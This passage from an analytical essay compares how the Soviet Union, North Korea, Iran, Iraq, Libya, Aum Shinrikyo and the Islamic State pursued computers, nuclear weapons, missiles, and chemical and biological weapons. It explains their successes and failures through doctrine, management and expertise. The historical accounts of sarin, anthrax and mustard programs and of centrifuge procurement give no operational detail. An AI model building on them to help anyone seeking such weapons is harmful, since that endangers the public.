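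The Soviet government decided to copy IBM's System/360. Sources date the decision from 1966 to 1969, probably because it was made in stages. In *How IBM Won*, Bodrova and Kalinov (2025) found from declassified archives that the leadership had admitted by 1967 that its earlier measures had failed and the gap was growing. Bodrova and Kalinov blame ministries that put their own interests first, and leaders who did not grasp how important computers were. The government ignored alternatives that leading scientists proposed.

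Copying the IBM System/360 was a defensible choice, because it gave access to a large stock of existing programs, and companies in the United States, Britain and West Germany also sold computers modeled on it. The Soviet version, called Ryad, failed because it was poorly executed. According to *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017), the original hope was to have 35,000 machines across the Soviet bloc by 1980. *RYAD* reports that factories eventually built a little over 15,000, and that few were fully compatible with IBM's and many were unreliable. The first came out in about 1972, seven years after IBM's first System/360 deliveries and two years after IBM had announced the next generation.

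Chips were the industry's weakest part, although they had an enclave of their own. In 1962 Khrushchev approved a center for microelectronics at Zelenograd, outside Moscow, at the urging of two American engineers who had spied for the Soviet Union and then defected. Engineers there copied American chips, often well. Intel began selling its 8080 microprocessor in 1974, but the earliest known use of the Soviet copy was in 1979. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, a copy that arrives five years late has less than a fifth as many as the latest model. A similar delay mattered less for the atomic bomb, because the Soviet copy was as destructive as the original even though it came four years later.

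### Doctrine, planning, demand and export controls

The campaign against cybernetics explains little of this lag. It ended more than a decade before the first Ryad computers appeared, and Soviet engineers built good machines even during its worst years.

Central planning did more damage. A chip factory depends on hundreds of suppliers of very pure chemicals, glass and precision machinery, and a patron in Moscow could not give all of them top priority. Planners rewarded factories for the number of machines they shipped, not for software, repairs or working disk drives. A plant that met its quota had no reason to stop production to install a better design.

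Weak civilian demand also held back Soviet computing. American companies bought computers to save money, and their orders paid for the next generation of chips. IBM took more than a thousand orders for the System/360 in its first month. A Soviet factory manager could not go bankrupt, and often did not want a computer to keep an accurate record of his hidden stocks. Without mass production, Soviet engineers had fewer chances to learn why so many chips came out defective.

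The effect of export controls is harder to judge. From about 1950 the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced equipment to the Soviet bloc. Soviet agents and front companies evaded the rules often enough to obtain sample chips and some machinery, but they could not easily get spare parts, training or the manufacturer's help when something broke. The controls probably affected chipmaking more than computer design, and mattered more as equipment grew more complicated. They cannot fully explain the Soviet lag in computing, since British and French computer makers also lost ground to IBM without facing the same controls.

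Planning was probably the largest cause of the Soviet lag in computing, followed closely by weak demand, which planning did much to create. But planning was also party doctrine. Soviet leaders could drop a dictionary entry about cybernetics in a year, but giving up state ownership and central plans would have meant abandoning what the party stood for. Democratic governments have also run wasteful state industries, but they could sell them or open them to competition without changing the regime. In this broader sense, Soviet dogma did hold back computing, because the party's economic beliefs applied even inside the protected enclaves.

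### What the science cities left behind

After 1991, Russian government spending on research fell by about 75% as a share of GDP, which was itself shrinking, and half the country's researchers lost their jobs. To see what survived, Schweiger and colleagues matched 79 municipalities containing science cities with others that had similar locations, populations, factories and universities in the 1940s and 1950s.

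In 2010, the share of residents with a university degree was about 4.5 percentage points higher in the science cities. CEPR's *Long-run effects of R&D place-based policies*, a summary of the research, reports that skilled workers there earned about $250 a month more. Many scientists had been unwilling or unable to leave, and they attracted employers who needed educated staff.

The effect on invention was positive but small. Between 2006 and 2015, inventors in an average science city accounted for about nine more European patent applications than those in its matched town, or less than one a year. Excluding the 14 cities that the Russian government has resumed supporting lowers the estimate by about 65%, to roughly three applications. Some of the gain also came at the expense of other places, because the Soviet government had moved scientists in from elsewhere.

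By contrast, Chinese counties that received large Soviet-aided factories in the 1950s were 80% more productive than comparable counties in 1982 but 20% less productive by 2010, according to Heblich, Seror and colleagues in *Industrial clusters in the long run*. The two countries differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but the contrast fits Waldinger's finding that losing scientists did more lasting damage to German universities than losing buildings.

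### Which technologies suit an enclave

Enclaves suit technologies that the state buys in small numbers and can test directly, such as warheads, long-range missiles and satellites. A bureau can build a few dozen rockets with hand-picked parts and throw away the bad ones, whatever the cost. Its political patron needs to give priority to only a few suppliers, and can see for himself whether the rocket flies. It also helps if older designs stay useful, as those of nuclear missiles do.

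Enclaves are poorly suited to technologies that improve through mass production and criticism from many users. A patron could protect Lebedev's laboratory, but he could not make thousands of managers want computers or thousands of suppliers deliver pure materials on time. That would have required changing the rules for most of the economy. China's leaders began making such changes after 1978, when they gave up class struggle and much of central planning but kept one-party rule.

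## North Korea and Iran: acquiring established weapons in isolation

North Korea never made reforms like China's. It kept central planning, hereditary rule and an official creed of national self-reliance called *juche*, yet built nuclear weapons and missiles that can probably reach the United States. Iran has a far larger economy and a much stronger university system, but no nuclear weapons. Althaus and colleagues count both among the three states that fanatical ideologies clearly govern today. Because both sought weapons that other countries had built decades earlier, they are weak evidence about whether such regimes can lead in technology, though good evidence about whether they can catch up.

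### A lag of about sixty years

| Milestone | First country | North Korea | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium enriched to 20% | United States, 1944 | Date unknown | 2010 (66 years later) |
| Nuclear explosion | United States, July 1945 | October 2006 (61 years) | None |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | September 2017 (65 years) | None |
| Intercontinental missile | Soviet Union, August 1957 | July 2017 (60 years) | None |
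| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | December 2012 (55 years) | February 2009 (51 years) |

North Korea's September 2017 nuclear test probably had a yield well over 100 kilotons. That fits the country's claim to have tested a hydrogen bomb, though the device could have been a fission bomb boosted with a little fusion fuel.

These lags make North Korea look slower than it was, because it started well after 1945. Its founder, Kim Il Sung, asked the Soviet Union and China for help developing nuclear weapons in the early 1960s, and both refused. In about 1979 he ordered a reactor suited to making plutonium. North Korea held its first test 27 years later, or 19 years excluding the eight when a deal with the United States froze plutonium production. Stalin's project took seven years from his first order to its first test.

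Poverty explains part of the delay, but a poor state can achieve a lot by concentrating its resources on one goal. North Korea put a satellite into orbit seven weeks before South Korea did, although South Korea's economy was about forty times as large and its rocket had a Russian first stage.

### What North Korea imported and what it made

During the Cold War, North Korea sent around 250 specialists to the Soviet nuclear research institute at Dubna. *Assessing North Korean Nuclear Intentions and Capacities* (Hymans 2008) reports that only about 25 of them defended a thesis and two earned a doctorate. Hymans took this as a sign of weak talent, but the Soviet doctorate ranked above a Western PhD, so the low number of doctorates is weaker evidence than it seems.

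The Soviet Union also supplied a small research reactor in the 1960s. North Korea based the reactor that made its plutonium mostly on published British designs. It built the Yongbyon complex on a flood plain. Storms in 1995 and 1996 knocked out the main power supply for several months, and equipment froze when winter came.

The missile program followed a similar path. North Korea obtained Soviet-designed Scud missiles from Egypt in about 1980, was flying its own copies by 1984, and spent the next decade developing larger ones. It also tried to hire foreign missile specialists. In 1992 Russian officials stopped several dozen at a Moscow airport on their way to Pyongyang, and nobody outside North Korea knows how many others got through.

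Haggard and Cheung (2020), in *North Korea's Nuclear and Missile Programs*, call North Korea's approach an "authoritarian mobilization model", in which the leader picks a few programs and gives them first claim on the country's scientists, heavy industry and foreign purchasing agents, for decades if necessary. On this view, foreign technology was useful because North Korea had already built the institutes and factories that could absorb it. Haggard and Cheung also credit the program with a culture of taking risks and learning from mistakes. The evidence for that culture is thinner, because outsiders infer it largely from the weapons' eventual success.

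North Korea's ideology seems to have helped its nuclear program more than it hurt it. *Saving Socialism* (2026), a study of North Korean newspapers and magazines, finds that the leadership's main conclusions from the Soviet collapse were that it needed tighter ideological control over the population and a nuclear weapon of its own. No part of *juche* contradicts nuclear physics, and a doctrine of self-reliance gives engineers a patriotic reason to master a technology instead of buying it.

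Russia may now be helping North Korea again. North Korea has supplied Russia with shells and missiles for the war in Ukraine since 2023 and with troops since 2024. South Korean officials suspect that Russia provides military technology as part of the exchange, though how much is unclear. In May 2024 a North Korean rocket carrying a satellite exploded soon after launch. It used a new type of engine, which analysts linked to Russian help.

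### Apartments for scientists, hunger for others

After taking power in late 2011, Kim Jong Un purged the army and the party and had his uncle executed. But he shielded missile and nuclear scientists from the purges, gave them new apartments and better food, and apparently hired and promoted them on merit, according to the Norwegian political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer in Good Authority's *Why North Korea succeeded at getting nuclear weapons* (2018).

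Kim Jong Un also tolerated failure. When a satellite launch failed in April 2012, state television admitted it, whereas North Korea had claimed that earlier failed launches had reached orbit. In 2016 the country tested 26 missiles, and 10 failed, according to a database cited by Calamur (2017). Kim kept testing much more often than his father or grandfather had.

This tolerance may be less secure than it looks. Vipin Narang, an American political scientist, told Calamur that Kim might well have threatened the scientists' lives. The tolerance also has not extended to every weapon. In May 2025 a new destroyer tipped over at its launch in front of Kim, who called the accident a criminal act. The authorities detained the shipyard's chief engineer and several other officials.

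Ordinary North Koreans bore the burden of the weapons program. A famine in the 1990s killed at least several hundred thousand people, and UN agencies estimated in the early 2020s that more than 40% of the population was undernourished. Leaving was very difficult, and Persuasion's *Why North Korea Survives* observes that few autocracies restrict emigration as much. Ending the program would not by itself have fed everyone, because collective farming and the loss of Soviet aid caused much of the hunger. But a government that had to win elections could not have kept up such spending through a famine.

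Theft has brought North Korea money that its own economy could not. In 2024 a UN panel said it was investigating cyberattacks that had allegedly earned the country about $3 billion since 2017. The FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. The Bybit theft equals about 5% of the country's annual output as Althaus and colleagues estimate it, or a fifth of its yearly military spending, though thieves lose some of the value in laundering it. The regime therefore depends on richer, more open economies for cash as well as for designs.

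Estimates of North Korea's arsenal vary widely. Kristensen and Korda (2021) thought the country had enough material for 40 to 50 weapons but might have assembled fewer. On August 19, 2026, President Trump said it had 57. The next day South Korea's defense minister, Ahn Gyu-back, told parliament that the usual estimate was 80 to 120 (CNA, *South Korea estimates North Korea has up to 120 nuclear warheads*, 2026). He later said the figure came from a private research institute (IANS, *North Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons*, 2026).

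The missiles are also less proven than the number of tests suggests. Through 2025, North Korea had fired its intercontinental missiles only on very steep paths into nearby seas, so outsiders cannot be sure a warhead would survive a normal flight to the United States.

### One supplier and three customers

In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took designs for uranium centrifuges from his employer in the Netherlands and used them to build Pakistan's enrichment program. From the late 1980s he and a network of foreign businessmen sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, until Western governments exposed the network in 2003 and 2004. The three customers bought similar goods, so comparing their results helps show how much success depends on the buyer.

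Libya gained nothing from the nuclear technology it bought. *Botching the Bomb* (Hymans, 2012) reports that the country bought everything Khan had to offer, but that much of the equipment was still in its packing crates when inspectors arrived after Muammar Gaddafi gave up the program in 2003. Iran began buying in 1987 and announced its first enriched uranium in 2006. North Korea obtained the technology in the late 1990s and showed visiting American scientists a large enrichment plant in 2010.

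The comparison is rough, because Libya complained that Khan had sold it outdated machines and Iran suspended enrichment for about two years during negotiations. Even so, the ranking matches how much each country had invested in its own people, and stolen or purchased technology helps a country catch up only if it can make that technology work. North Korea had already spent decades running a reactor and separating plutonium. Gaddafi regarded university scientists as a source of opposition, paid his nuclear staff badly and made them do military service. Braut-Hegghammer reports that the regime did not seem to notice when they stayed away from work for long periods.

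### Iranian science under clerical rule

Iran had more scientists to draw on than Libya or North Korea. After the 1979 revolution, its new clerical rulers closed the universities for about three years to purge them of Western and leftist influence. They then greatly expanded the universities, and by the mid-2010s Iran had more than four million students. For over a decade it has been among the twenty countries that publish the most scientific papers, although it also has one of the highest retraction rates.

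Religious doctrine has done little direct damage to Iranian natural science. In 2002 the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, approved research on human embryonic stem cells while the United States was restricting public funding for it. Doctrine has constrained the social sciences more, which Khamenei said in 2009 were spreading religious doubt. Althaus and colleagues call roughly this pattern differential intellectual regress.

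Iran's regime has lost talent mainly through exclusion, repression and emigration. It bars members of the Baha'i faith, the country's largest non-Muslim minority, from universities. In 2011 it arrested Omid Kokabee, a young laser physicist who later said he had refused to do military research, and held him for about five years. Many of the best students leave. Maryam Mirzakhani, who studied at Sharif University in Tehran, was a professor at Stanford when she became the first woman to win the Fields Medal, mathematics' most famous prize. Nobody has a reliable count of the researchers Iran has lost this way.

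Hymans expected politics to hold back the nuclear program too. He cited a study of Iranian management which found that the state prefers loyal employees to skilled ones because it considers skills easier to teach than loyalty. By his count, Iran had needed 25 years just to start accumulating uranium enriched to 20%, well short of weapons grade. American and Israeli officials had predicted an Iranian bomb by 2000, then 2005, then 2010, then 2015.

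Iran did much better with missiles and drones. It bought Scuds and larger missiles from North Korea, then developed its own solid-fueled models. Sanctions also pushed it toward weapons it could build cheaply from whatever parts it could get. One was the Shahed-136, a long-range drone that explodes on its target. The Shahed uses ordinary commercial electronics, many of them Western, so it did not advance the frontier in any component. But Russia began using it in Ukraine in 2022 and then manufacturing it, and in 2025 the US military deployed a drone modeled on it.

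### Sabotage, assassinations and two wars

The United States and Israel tried for years to slow Iran's nuclear program without open war. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged its centrifuges in 2010, and assassins killed four scientists between 2010 and 2012 and another, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, in November 2020. Fakhrizadeh had led Iran's secret weapons project, which Iran halted in 2003, according to American intelligence. A 2015 agreement with world powers limited enrichment more effectively than the attacks had, but President Trump withdrew from it in 2018.

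Hymans had warned that bombings and assassinations would unite scientists behind rulers they might otherwise resent. Iran's response to an explosion that damaged its main enrichment plant in April 2021 fits his warning. Within days, it announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, closer to weapons grade than ever before. By June 13, 2025, it had 440.9 kilograms of this material, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further, by the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) usual rule of thumb.

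That day Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign, which the United States joined. Israel also killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. The campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States and Israel launched a second war on February 28, 2026, and hit nuclear sites again.

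Waldinger's work on German universities suggests that the scientists may be harder to replace than the buildings. But Iran is better placed than Germany was, because its program is about forty years old, many people know how it works, and its universities are still training more people.

The current state of the program is uncertain. On November 13, 2026, the IAEA reported that Iran had still not let inspectors return to any of the sites bombed in 2025. It was also "increasingly concerned" about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran declared in 2025 but has never let it inspect. The agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). It also cannot establish the size or location of Iran's uranium stockpile, according to EconoTimes'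 *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" six days after the IAEA's report.

Iran's lack of a bomb is poor evidence of scientific weakness. By 2025 it had done most of the slow industrial work, and American intelligence still judged that Iran had not decided to build a weapon. In hindsight, stopping at 60% enrichment may have been the worst strategic choice available, because it gave Israel a reason to attack without giving Iran a weapon to deter the attack.

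38 North's *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)* (2026) argues that the main difference between the two countries was their neighbors. In 1994 the United States considered bombing Yongbyon, and South Korea's president, Kim Young-sam, pleaded with it not to. His two successors also ruled out force. Israel, by contrast, attacked reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and then attacked Iran. The article concedes that Israel had an easier choice, since much of South Korea lies within range of North Korean artillery. This explains well why North Korea had time to finish, but not why it succeeded when Libya failed, even though nobody bombed Libya's nuclear sites during its decades of effort.

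### Iraq, Libya and two explanations of failure

Hymans tries to explain why nuclear weapons projects have become slower and less successful even as the technology has become older and easier to find. All seven countries that launched dedicated projects before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten that have launched them since, only three succeeded, taking about 17 years on average.

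He blames management. Building a bomb requires thousands of skilled people to cooperate and to report problems, which they do best when their bosses respect their professional judgment. Most of the states that have recently tried to build one have been what political scientists call neopatrimonial regimes, in which power depends on personal ties to the ruler rather than on rules or offices. Their rulers tend to set impossible deadlines, promote favorites and threaten anyone who disappoints them.

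Iraq is his main example. After Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein released his best nuclear scientist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from house arrest and put him in charge of a weapons project. In 1987 Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took over and asked Mahdi Obeidi, who led the centrifuge team, how long the first machine would take. Obeidi thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so, and promised one. Kamel gave him 45 days, and the rushed machine cracked on its first run. By the Gulf War of 1991 Iraq had spent ten years and $1 billion without producing any weapons-grade uranium.

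In *Unclear Physics* (2016), a book based on archives and interviews with Iraqi and Libyan scientists, Braut-Hegghammer finds nearly the opposite problem. Saddam and Gaddafi had weakned their own state institutions to protect themselves from coups, so they had no good way to find out what their scientists were doing, and the programs drifted without competent supervision. She thinks Iraq was close to a breakthrough in 1990 and would most probably have had a bomb by the mid-to-late 1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait, whereas Hymans thinks the program had already collapsed for internal reasons.

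The timing supports Braut-Hegghammer's explanation of the early failures. The political scientist Gaurav Kampani points out, in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), that Saddam largely left the scientists alone from 1981 to 1987 and that they still made little progress. Jafar himself ran the project in an authoritarian way and kept its teams from talking to one another. Kampani also asks why Iraq's missile and chemical weapons programs succeeded under the same ruler.

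The Soviet centrifuge project is another reason to doubt that threats and deadlines alone make projects fail. Max Steenbeck's group had about a month to separate uranium or lose its project, and it succeeded. But Steenbeck had already been working on the problem for some time, and Beria could check what he was told against rival teams and foreign intelligence. Kamel also made his scientists compete and repeat one another's work, but the deadline he gave Obeidi bore no relation to what the team could do. A ruler who cannot judge technical work can either neglect it or interfere with it, and Iraq seems to have suffered from neglect first and interference later.

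### Whether North Korea refutes Hymans

In 2008 Hymans wrote that a North Korean arsenal "might never happen at all". This was reasonable at the time, because the 2006 nuclear test had produced less than a kiloton, when North Korea had reportedly told China to expect four, and a long-range missile had failed that July. He thought the closest parallel was Romania under Nicolae Ceaușescu, where managers hid the state of a nuclear project from him and used forced labor to build reactors. In 2012 Hymans still wrote that North Korea's second test, in 2009, had not worked properly. By 2018 North Korea had conducted four more nuclear tests and flown missiles of intercontinental range.

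The forecast was badly wrong, but North Korea is evidence against only the second of two claims in Hymans's broader theory. The first is that nuclear projects go better when rulers respect their scientists' judgment. If anything, this is supported by what outsiders know of the apartments and promotions Kim Jong Un has given scientists and of his tolerance of failed launches. The second is that neopatrimonial regimes will usually fail to show that respect, so one can predict a project's fate from the kind of state that runs it. North Korea is a serious exception, and the Soviet Union and Mao's China had also shown their scientists such respect.

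Hymans answered critics in 2013 that "institutions are not destiny". In China, he argued, an exceptional manager, Nie Rongzhen, protected the scientists from political interference. This is fair as history, but it makes the theory less useful for forecasting. Any dictatorship might have a manager like Nie, so outsiders would need to know how its program is run before they could predict anything, and secretive states hide that information.

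The theory still does better than chance. In the same debate, Matthew Fuhrmann, another political scientist, used Hymans's data to identify ten neopatrimonial or nearly neopatrimonial regimes among the seventeen that pursued the bomb. Four of the ten succeeded (China, India, Pakistan and North Korea), compared with six of the other seven. The comparison is crude, since the ten regimes were poorer on average and mostly started later, when outside pressure was greater, and Hymans disputes India's classification. But a 40% success rate is much too high for other countries to assume that such a regime will fail on its own.

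Braut-Hegghammer's explanation fits North Korea better, though she offered it after the fact. She stresses that Kim Jong Un made the weapons his first priority, which Saddam and Gaddafi never consistently did. His attention may explain the rapid progress after 2011, but North Korea had tested two devices and built an enrichment plant before he took power. She also classes North Korea as a strong state, which is hard to reconcile with a famine it could not prevent. It was strong in the narrower sense that it could direct people and materials to one purpose for decades and punish anyone who diverted them.

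Belfer Center's *Explaining North Korea's Unlikely Success*, a summary of a Harvard seminar, suggests that the Kims managed to build nuclear weapons and Saddam did not because the Kims were secure enough at home to follow their program closely, while Saddam was preoccupied with the constant risk of coups and ethnic revolt. The evidence for Iraq comes from scientists who worked there. According to the summary, there is too little evidence from inside North Korea's program to test the explanation properly.

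If this is right, indoctrination and terror may have helped the program by making the ruler safe. But they did not make it efficient. North Korea built its main nuclear complex on a flood plain and wasted years, and its first test fizzled. The program could survive these mistakes because the weapon it was copying was still worth having decades later.

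## Weapons programs of fanatical groups without a state

North Korea could waste years on its bomb because it could use a country's schools, factories and police. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, had to buy or build everything itself. It first attempted a mass attack in 1990, and the police shut down its weapons work five years later. The Islamic State fell between the two. No country recognized it, but from 2014 it governed millions of people in Iraq and Syria and controlled the city of Mosul and its university.

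Both groups were at least as fanatical as the governments of Hitler and Stalin, and both succeeded at some technical work but failed at the rest. *Comparative analysis of VNSA complex engineering efforts* finds that such mixed results are common, and that some violent groups manage impressive engineering without a state, though none can be sure of succeeding.

### Aum Shinrikyo's people and money

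Shoko Asahara, a partly blind practitioner of acupuncture and Chinese medicine, founded Aum as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. He predicted an apocalypse. At first he taught that his followers could help avert it, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* traces the last change to the parliamentary election of 1990, when the sect spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes.

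Much of the evidence about the weapons comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), which draws on interviews with former members, some on death row. Japanese investigators had concentrated on the chemical weapons, which had killed people, and apparently nobody had questioned the members in any detail about the biological ones.

By 1995 Aum had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, as well as offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. It spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological program, had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had studied virology at the doctoral level. Another senior member was a physician. About a dozen people in Asahara's inner circle carried out the attacks and murders, while ordinary members staffed the production sites, often without knowing what the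 sites were for.

The leaders had trouble telling a feasible weapon from a fantasy. Members searched Nikola Tesla's archive in Serbia for notes on machines that cause earthquakes. The sect bought land in Australia, hoping to find uranium for a nuclear bomb, and acquired a Soviet-made military helicopter. Bleek writes that the sect tended to lose interest quickly and pay little attention to technical problems.

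### Ten failed biological attacks

In 1990 Aum sprayed a liquid meant to contain botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison, from trucks near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace. Nobody fell ill, and the police did not notice. In 1993 the sect tried anthrax and then botulinum toxin again. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*, an article about another sect's attack, counts ten failed attempts by Aum to use the two agents.

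Bleek thinks the most plausible explanation is that Aum never had bacteria capable of hurting anyone. Its leaders had good reason to suspect this in 1990, because the mice they tested the liquid on had stayed healthy, and a member who fell into a vat of it and nearly drowned had shown no sign of poisoning. They sent out the trucks anyway, and in 1993 they again started producing in bulk before they had any evidence that the product was dangerous.

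Asahara eventually decided that the United States had exaggerated the threat of biological weapons to lure groups like his away from more effective weapons. The theory was absurd, but it supported the sensible decision to put more effort into chemical weapons. Asahara was dogmatic about prophecy and his own authority, but fairly flexible about methods of killing.

### The sarin attacks

Aum made small amounts of several chemical agents and a larger amount of sarin, a nerve agent. Zanders (2016), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, describes three deliberate releases. The first was an attempt to kill the leader of a rival religious group, but the equipment malfunctioned and contaminated the attackers. The second, in the town of Matsumoto on June 27, 1994, killed seven people. The third, on the Tokyo subway on March 20, 1995, killed thirteen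 and injured more than 5,500.

Danzig and colleagues suggest that the chemists succeeded where the biologists failed because biological weapons require more tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn by doing and cannot easily get from a book. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* quotes this explanation but also cites critics who think tacit knowledge matters in every science. The sociologist Harry Collins has argued that people need some tacit knowledge even to use a bread machine.

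Aum's staffing offers a simpler explanation. The sect had a trained chemist working on chemistry, but a virologist, Endo, ran its bacterial work. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news summary of the first edition of the Danzig report, notes that Endo had little experience with dangerous bacteria. Better training and an easier problem probably both helped the chemists, and a single case can't show which helped more.

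### What devotion cost Aum and what it gained

Danzig and colleagues found that Aum chose its technical staff from trusted believers, much as insecure dictators prefer loyal advisers to able ones. Endo owed his rank mainly to his religious standing and success at raising money. The chemist, who was better qualified for his job, had little power. Asahara demanded immediate attacks and kept inflating production targets, which led to accidents and failed operations. The senior members who ran the projects often exaggerated their progress to please him. They also did much of the daily work, including driving the trucks, so Asahara had no independent source to correct their reports.

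Secrecy cut the sect off from outside experts and made it nervous. In the autumn of 1990 the police arrested three of its leaders for fraud in a land purchase. The police did not know that Aum was building a chemical weapons plant on the land, but Aum assumed a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. It did not revive the biological work until 1992. According to CNAS, fear of the police made the sect shelve its programs several times, even though the police were very lax in pursuing it.

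Devotion also had technical benefits. It gave Aum cheap labor and money, and few members informed on the sect. Those who had taken part in an early murder could hardly leave or go to the police. Above all, the sect kept trying after four years without a single casualty, when most organizations would have abandoned unconventional weapons. Its first mass killing came only after that.

Aum also had a legal advantage. Japan recognized it as a religious corporation in August 1989, which gave it tax advantages and some protection from state interference. This status proved useful in the summer of 1993, when Aum sprayed its supposed anthrax from the roof of its eight-story building in Kameido, a district of Tokyo. *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* reports that residents made 118 complaints about the smell on July 1 alone. Officials had asked to look inside the building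 the day before, but members refused. The authorities already suspected Aum of abducting people but, lacking strong evidence, had not restricted its activities. The police took samples of the substance but did not have them tested until after the subway attack, almost two years later.

For a while, religious freedom gave Aum some of the privacy that a state gets from its borders. Aum abruptly lost that privacy two days after the subway attack, when police raided its buildings. They arrested hundreds of people. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, between 80% and 90% of the members left. The Soviet Union could forbid its scientists to leave, but Aum could not do this once its leaders were in jail.

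### The Islamic State's chemical weapons

When the Islamic State captured Mosul in June 2014, it gained laboratories, chemicals and specialized equipment that Aum would have needed years to assemble. *ISIL (Da’esh) Chemical and Biological Weapons Program in Iraq*, a summary by UNITAD, the United Nations team that investigated the Islamic State's crimes, describes how the group turned the University of Mosul into a center for chemical weapons. The group also tested poisons on prisoners to find out how much would kill them.

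The group advertised jobs for scientists and attracted people from the United States, France, Britain and Belgium, according to UN News' *UN investigative team outlines findings around ISIL chemical weapons use*. Hundreds of its members worked on chemical weapons in some capacity, but far fewer understood the science. Global Issues' *‘Turning point’ reached for survivors of ISIL crimes in Iraq* (2021) quotes the head of the UN team on the "small teams" of qualified experts, some of them foreigners, whose arrival made the program more sophisticated.

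One alleged expert, Sulayman Dawud al-Bakkar, had reportedly worked in Saddam Hussein's chemical weapons program. American special forces captured him in February 2016. SIPRI's *Chemical and biological security threats* cites reports that the Islamic State replaced him with an Iraqi doctor who had worked at the University of Baghdad under Saddam. If these reports are right, the group relied partly on expertise that an earlier, largely secular dictatorship had paid for.

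The results were crude. UNITAD found that the group developed at least eight toxic substances and made weapons from two. On March 8, 2016, a few weeks after al-Bakkar's capture, it fired at least 27 rockets containing sulfur mustard, a blistering agent first used in the First World War, at the Shia Turkmen town of Taza Khurmatu. Two children died, and thousands of people sought treatment. UNITAD lists at least 12 other possible chemical attacks in Iraq, while the Arms Control Association's *Iraqi Forces Take Chemical Weapons Site* cites a count of at least 52 across Iraq and Syria by late 2016. A Pentagon spokesman said the group used its mustard agent mainly to irritate the skin and frighten people.

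The Islamic State's leaders also paid fighters a bonus for using chemical weapons. Such a bonus gives a commander a reason to fire a weapon that doesn't work well, and does little to help the weapon's makers learn what went wrong.

### Why mortars and drones went better

The same organization was much better at making ordinary weapons. UN News reports that the group's manufacturing committee had a monthly budget of more than $1 million, plus funds for raw materials, and that payroll records list more than 1,000 fighters in production. In late 2016 Conflict Armament Research, a British organization that traces weapons in war zones, inspected captured workshops in eastern Mosul. It found that the workshops made mortars and shells to standard designs, checked their quality and reported regularly to a central authority.

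The group also adapted small commercial drones to watch its enemies and drop explosives on them. General Raymond Thomas, who commanded American special operations forces, said in 2017 that as many as 70 drones had flown in one day of the fighting around Mosul and had nearly halted the Iraqi advance. Better jamming and the group's loss of territory reduced the threat within months.

Like Iran's Shahed, the Islamic State's drones relied on existing commercial technology. But the group was early in using cheap drones as weapons on a large scale, and armies with far more money had not prepared for it.

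As with Soviet missiles, the makers of these weapons quickly found out whether they worked. A shell that does not fit its mortar is obviously defective, and a drone's camera shows where the explosive landed. If a drone crashed, the group lost a few hundred or a few thousand dollars and could try again the next day. The makers and users were often in the same city, so complaints reached the makers quickly. Chemical rockets are harder to assess because they take effect on the enemy's side of the line, where the firing unit cannot easily measure the results. Islamic State doctrine also did not conflict with metalworking or electronics, and a workshop manager could report a bad batch of shells without questioning the caliph.

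### How much of the failure was due to fanaticism

| | Aum Shinrikyo | Islamic State |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people | A few scientists, chosen from among believers | Small expert teams, partly foreign |
| Time | About five years, with long interruptions | Less than three years in Mosul |
| Space | About two dozen properties in Japan | A captured university and other sites in Iraq |
| Testing | Some animal tests, whose results leaders ignored | Prisoners for poisons; daily combat for shells and drones |
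| Response to failure | Kept trying, but rarely found the cause | Rapid changes to drones; little evidence on chemical weapons |

It is difficult to say how much fanaticism harmed Aum's biological weapons program, because fanaticism is also the reason the program existed. A fair test would compare Aum with a group that had the same money and training but no fanaticism. Such groups hardly exist, since few people who are not fanatics want to kill random strangers with biological weapons.

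Comparing each group's own projects is more useful. Asahara ruled both Aum's chemists and its biologists, so his interference cannot explain why only the chemists killed anyone. Differences in training and in the difficulty of the work explain that better. Bleek thinks Aum's bungling mattered about as much as the difficulty of biological weapons, but he also lists several later obstacles that would probably have stopped the sect even if it had overcome the first. A calmer and more honest Aum would therefore probably have failed at biological weapons too, though it would have wasted less money. Fanaticism may have hindered the chemical program more, since that program had a weapon that worked. Aum rushed the subway attack to forestall a police raid, and with more time it might have killed many more people.

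For the Islamic State, outside pressure was probably the largest cause. Its specialists worked under air attack, and Iraqi forces retook the university in January 2017. UNITAD adds that the authorities may have stopped four attempted chemical attacks in Baghdad in the summer of 2016. But the pressure resulted partly from the group's beliefs. The group massacred civilians, filmed murders and declared war on nearly everyone, which brought dozens of governments into a coalition against it. A movement that treats every outsider as an enemy is unlikely to get the decades of peace that a state can hope for while it quietly builds a weapon.

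### Whether AI helps novices

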